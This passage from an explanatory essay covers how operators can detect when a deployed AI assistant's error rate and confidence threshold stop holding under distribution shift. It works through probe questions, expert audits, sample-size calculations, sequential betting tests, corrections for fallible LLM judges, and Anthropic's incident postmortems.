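They trained the classifier on one easy and one very hard set of maths problems, then estimated accuracy on eight other sets of science and maths questions. The estimates' average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. With two training sets of medium difficulty, it ranged from 9 to 19 points. The best version of Garg and colleagues' method was typically off by about 8 points. These estimates are too rough for an operator who needs to know whether the selective error is 5% or 10%.

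These accuracy estimates may still help an operator decide where to look. For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy across question sets was at least 0.90 with the easy and hard training sets. A signal that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones can still track average accuracy, because its errors on individual answers partly cancel out. Results were less consistent on real user conversations, which another language model graded. There, the estimates followed the grades across categories of conversation for only four of the nine models.

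*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that earlier methods take all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under distribution shift. It proposes adding evidence from a second, more broadly trained model.

More evidence of this kind can't remove the need for assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data works for every shift. In the influenza example, the share of messages with a certain description of symptoms falls from 50% in winter to 18% in summer. If influenza itself has become rarer (a label shift), the answer "influenza" to that description is now right only half the time, down from 90%. If the service has instead gained users who seldom have these symptoms, but who are just as likely to have influenza when they do (a covariate shift), the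 answer is still right 90% of the time. The share of messages falls to 18% in both cases, so it can't show whether the answer is right 50% or 90% of the time.

### Why inputs can't reveal an outcome shift

In the earlier example, a regulator changes a drug's maximum dose while patients go on writing the same kinds of messages. Everything that software calculates from those messages, including the assistant's answers, confidence scores and abstentions, has the same distribution after the change as before it. A monitor of these quantities is therefore no more likely to raise an alarm after the change, whatever statistic it uses. If it has a 3% chance of a false alarm on an ordinary morning, it has a 3% chance of detecting the shift on the morning after the change.

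*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and tests it on data from two fields. When only the link between inputs and outcomes changed, none of the label-free measures changed at all.

A drift test can detect an outcome shift only if a covariate shift happens to accompany it. For example, patients might ask about the new limit or complain that a pharmacist refused their prescription, and the test could detect these unusual messages. Where outcome shifts have a known source, such as a regulator's list of dose changes, monitoring that source is more dependable.

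### Fixed probe questions

A fixed set of questions with known answers tests the system rather than the queries it receives. The operator reruns the set after every change of model, settings or prompt, as with the archived cases in the previous section, and compares the answers and scores.

Testing both versions on the same questions makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one 130. If the versions were tested on separate random samples, the difference would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive. If they were tested on the same questions, only the answers that changed between right and wrong matter. If 45 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the difference is 30/√60, or about 3.9 standard errors.

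Probes can also reveal changes that a supplier has not announced. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly sends a one-token prompt to a commercial model and tracks the probabilities of its one-token reply. This was enough to detect a single step of additional training. Many suppliers don't reveal token probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops tests that use only the model's replies. The possible changes it lists include further training, lower numerical precision and a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before the user's message). Such tests can show that something has changed, but not whether the threshold still works. To check that, the operator has to rerun the questions with known answers.

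Fixed test questions can't reveal covariate or label shift, because they stay the same when the traffic changes. They can reveal an outcome shift only after someone updates the reference answers, and that person already knows about the shift.

### Expert audits and real outcomes

In an audit, experts check a sample of the answers the system gave. An audit can detect any of the four shifts that raises the selective error, provided the sample is large enough and the experts know the current right answers. If the experts also record each answer's confidence score, they can check whether answers at 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time.

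Real outcomes can expose mistakes that the experts would also make, such as approving a treatment that turns out to harm patients. But outcomes often arrive late and can be hard to attribute to one answer.

With enough outcomes, an operator can also learn what kind of repair is needed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict loan defaults. It asks whether, given the number of loans that defaulted in a month, the defaults fell on the loans that the model considered riskiest. Suppose one loan has a 10% predicted risk and another 50%, which are odds of 1:9 and 1:1. If exactly one of them defaults, the chance that it is the second is

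1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9.

If a recession doubles every loan's odds, the chance is still 0.9, because the factor of two cancels out. If the calibration slope *b* falls to 0.5, each loan's odds become the square root of what they were, and the chance drops to 0.75. The test raises an alarm when the scores get worse at separating risks, but it does not detect a change in the overall level, which re-estimating *a* alone would correct. An operator would need a separate test for the level, since a threshold can fail when only the level changes.

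| Monitor | Covariate shift | Label shift | Outcome shift | Score shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for changed inputs | Yes, unless the new queries are rare | If the mix of messages changes | No | No, unless the test includes the settings and context |
| Abstention rate and scores | Only if the scores react | Only if the scores react | No | Yes |
| Accuracy estimates without labels | Often, but with large errors | Sometimes, but may give the wrong error rate | No | May mistake it for a change in accuracy |
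| Fixed probe questions | No | No | Only after someone updates the answers | Yes |
| Expert audits | Yes, with enough relevant cases | Yes | Yes, if the experts know the new answer | Yes, if errors increase |
| Real outcomes | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Yes, but late, if errors increase |

### How many answers to check

Suppose the medical assistant's selective error is normally 5%, and the operator wants to know if it rises to 10%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual approximation for the number of answers to check is

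n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% target for false alarms and the 80% target for detection. In 150 answers, the expected number of errors is 7.5 at the old rate and 15 at the new one. If the alarm is set at 12 errors, it has a 7% chance of going off when the rate hasn't changed and an 83% chance of detecting the rise. At 13 errors, those chances fall to 4% and 75%, so meeting both targets takes slightly more than 150 answers.

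Smaller rises require far more answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% requires about 3,100 answers, and detecting one from 0.1% to 0.2%, which might matter more for a dangerous drug, requires about 8,000. The same difficulty affected the monitor that Priye and colleagues simulated, which detected a small outcome shift only 11.3% of the time.

The sample also has to contain enough high-stakes queries. If they make up 0.1% of the traffic, a uniform sample needs about 150,000 answers to include 150 high-stakes ones. At two minutes per answer, a clinician would need 5,000 hours to check them all. Sampling 150 answers only from the high-stakes queries reduces this to five hours.

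An audit that oversamples in this way must weight its results by each group's share of traffic before estimating the overall error rate. Suppose clinicians check 150 ordinary answers and find 6 errors (4%), and check 150 high-stakes answers and find 15 (10%). The combined sample has an error rate of 7%, but the estimate for all traffic is 0.999 × 4% + 0.001 × 10%, or about 4.0%.

Oversampling works only for queries that the operator can identify. Some of the audit should remain a uniform sample to find kinds of query that nobody has thought of, but that sample would have to be large. A random sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including a query of a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic. A 95% chance requires a sample of 2,995. Choosing queries that are far from every past case should find some new kinds sooner.

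The traffic can also be too small. An assistant that gives 1,000 answers a day gives about one that is high-stakes, so collecting 150 takes five months even if clinicians check them all. The operator can instead have experts write test questions, or have a person check each high-stakes answer before the patient sees it, as the first phase of the Utah pilot requires for every renewal.

### Testing by betting

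The formula for 150 answers assumes that the operator tests the results once, but an operator who audits weekly will want to test them every week. An ordinary two-sided 5% test applied after each of ten equal batches has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard method with a 10% false alarm rate for a single look. It quickly exceeded that rate when they applied it repeatedly as data arrived.

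Their solution, like the test that Arnold and colleagues used to compare weather forecasts, stays valid at every look. In the simplest test of this kind, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each checked answer, multiplies it by

1 + k(error − 0.05),

where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With k = 2, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 2.9 and a right one by 0.9. The auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

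If the true error rate is 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the bets are fair. If the rate is lower, the auditor loses money on average. Either way, an auditor who stops at 20 can't expect to finish with more than the original stake of 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor looks and however long the audit continues.

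When the error rate is higher than 5%, the stake tends to grow. At 15%, its logarithm rises on average by

0.15 × ln 2.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.070

per audit. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm takes roughly 3.0/0.070, or 43 audits. For example, 6 errors in 40 audits give a stake of 16.5, and a seventh error on the next audit raises it to 48. With 2 errors in 40 audits, the stake is only 0.15.

The choice of k determines which increases the test can detect. With k = 2, the stake tends to shrink whenever the true error rate is below about 9%, so a rise from 5% to 8% would probably never cause an alarm. If the rate rises to 10%, the alarm takes about 257 audits with k = 2 and about 145 with k = 1.05, but larger increases take longer to detect with k = 1.05 than with k = 2.

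An auditor who doesn't know what to expect can split the stake between several values of k. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several such bets is also a valid bet and needs no correction for multiple tests. At a 15% error rate, putting half of the stake on k = 2 delays the alarm by at most about ten audits.

Another problem is that a long period of good results delays the alarm. After 200 audits at a 5% error rate, the stake at k = 2 has typically fallen below 0.0001. If the error rate then jumps to 15%, the alarm takes about 176 audits instead of 43, because the auditor first has to win back the losses. The remedy Podkopaev and Ramdas describe is to start a new test at every audit and raise the alarm as soon as any test succeeds. For these bets, that is equivalent to topping the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

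The guarantee then becomes weaker. A false alarm will eventually occur, and an alarm level of 20 guarantees only that the first one takes at least 20 audits on average. To guarantee an average of at least 1,000 audits, the operator has to raise the level to 1,000, and detecting a 15% error rate then takes roughly 100 audits. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a related method detects larger increases in the error rate sooner on average.

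Podkopaev and Ramdas's own test uses confidence limits instead of an explicit stake. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for the new error rate exceeds the upper limit for the old one by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. Using the upper limit allows for uncertainty about the old error rate, which added about 2.5 percentage points in their simulations with 1,000 calibration cases.

Because the test measures errors, it ignores changes that do no harm. In an experiment on an image classifier for handwritten digits, shifting the digit's position was the only one of three distortions that consistently caused an alarm, though it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment, on prediction sets for photographs with added fog, only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage enough to matter.

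When the error rate may drift, the test tracks the average rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent change. After 1,000 audits at a 5% error rate, the rate would have to stay at 15% for another 1,000 audits before the average reached 10%. Restarting the test regularly limits this delay.

Even a fast alarm comes after some harm. If the operator checks 10% of answers, as Doctronic will in the second phase of its pilot, 43 audits correspond to 430 answers. At a 15% error rate, about 65 of those are wrong, and the operator has not checked about 58 of the wrong ones.

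### Queries without a recorded answer

The operator rarely learns whether an answer the assistant withheld would have been right. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects answered queries if the operator learns the outcome only for patients who return.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for missing outcomes and covariate shift together. One version of their correction gives each case with a known outcome the weight

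(density among new cases / density among old cases) × 1 / (chance that such a case has a recorded outcome).

The first factor is the usual weight for covariate shift. The second corrects for missing outcomes. If only one in ten cases of some kind has a recorded outcome, each recorded case counts ten times. In tests on intensive care records, a refined version of this estimate came closer to the true error than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

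The correction assumes that the recorded information explains why some outcomes are missing. That assumption would fail if, for example, doctors ordered tests for patients who looked ill but did not write that down, and we couldn't detect this directly from the data. The correction also requires every kind of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome. A fixed abstention threshold violates this requirement because cases below the threshold have no chance of one.

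Operators can meet both conditions by grading a random sample of abstentions. Suppose the assistant answers 700 of 1,000 queries and abstains on 300. It still drafts answers to those 300, which patients never see, and clinicians grade 30 of the drafts, chosen at random. If 12 are wrong, an estimated 120 of the 300 would have been wrong and 180 right. At c = 9, giving those answers would have gained 180 points and lost 1,080, so the assistant was right to abstain on them as a group. With only 30 drafts graded, the number wrong among all 300 could plausibly be from about 70 to 180, but even 70 wrong answers would lose 630 points, while the 230 right ones would gain 230. Grading more drafts with scores just below the threshold would show whether the operator could safely lower it.

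### Graders who make mistakes

Experts are expensive, so operators often use a language model to grade answers. Suppose this model judge catches 80% of wrong answers but also marks 5% of right answers as wrong. When the true error rate is 5%, it reports

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%,

and when the true rate is 10%, it reports 12.5%. The reported rate is too high in both cases, and the rise looks smaller than it is.

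An operator who knows how accurate the judge is can calculate the true error rate from the reported one. A reported rate of 12.5% implies a true rate of (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this correction stays accurate when the true error rate changes, as long as the judge remains as accurate on right answers and on wrong answers as it was before. Some simpler corrections become inaccurate when the error rate changes. For example, an operator who found that the judge overstated the old error rate by 3.75 points, and kept subtracting that amount, would estimate 8.75% when the true rate is 10%.

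A new kind of query may change the judge's accuracy too. If a regulator lowers a maximum dose and the judge learned the old one, it will approve the answers that have become wrong. A correction based on old grades can't detect this because it assumes the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. A similar assumption applies when comparing two versions of a system. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a judge's grades with a small number of human ones in a betting test, which requires the judge to be equally accurate on both versions' answers.

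Fresh expert grades avoid these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few of them with many grades based on a model's predictions. In its simplest form, their estimate is

judge's error rate on all the other answers + (experts' error rate − judge's error rate) on the answers that experts checked.

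If the judge marks 6% of 10,000 answers wrong, and on a separate 200 answers the judge marks 5% wrong and experts mark 8% wrong, the estimated error rate for the 10,000 is 6 + (8 − 5) = 9%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a good judge makes it less variable.

One test used a small language model, with one expert-quality grade and 15 model-based grades at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest judge tested. With expert grades alone, the alarm came at step 530, 250 grades after the error passed the limit, so adding a judge saved between 30 and 80 expert grades. In a separate test on increasingly noisy images, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm, while the combined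 method did so about 160 steps after the error passed its limit.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree. In Utah, adding a second physician's review lowered the apparent error rate from 9% to 3%. If an operator sets the alarm limit using one grading standard and audits using another, the measured error rate could rise or fall only because the grading changed. Having two experts independently grade some of the same answers would show how large this effect might be.

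### What Anthropic's incident reports reveal

*A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how Anthropic's monitoring performed when bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Another bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

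Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

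Probe questions should run through the live system because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. Even then, if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, only about 8 of 1,000 probes will reach them, too few to move the average noticeably, compared with about 160 if the rate is 16%. The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Probes need to come from many separate sessions, because those in a single session could all miss the fault.

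In spring 2026, several changes reduced the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One was an instruction to give shorter replies, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16. Anthropic removed it on April 20 after finding that it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect the resulting 3% drop, and staff had been using different versions of the software from the public. Anthropic said it would run broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt. For a system that abstains, these should include the abstention rate, because a request for brevity also undid the trained abstention in Moon's experiments.

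Outsiders can do some of this monitoring. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account did not confirm every claim in the analysis, but it described similar symptoms.

The 2025 postmortem gives the share of requests that the bugs affected, but not the share of answers that were wrong, how often Claude abstained, or whether its confidence still matched its accuracy. A customer with a confidence threshold therefore could not tell from it whether the threshold had held. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience report errors and abstentions, but on fixed questions instead of real traffic. Measuring both in real traffic requires a random sample of conversations, which is difficult to get when privacy rules limit access mainly to conversations that users report.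 Such reports would probably overstate the error rate while leaving out confident mistakes that users never recognised.
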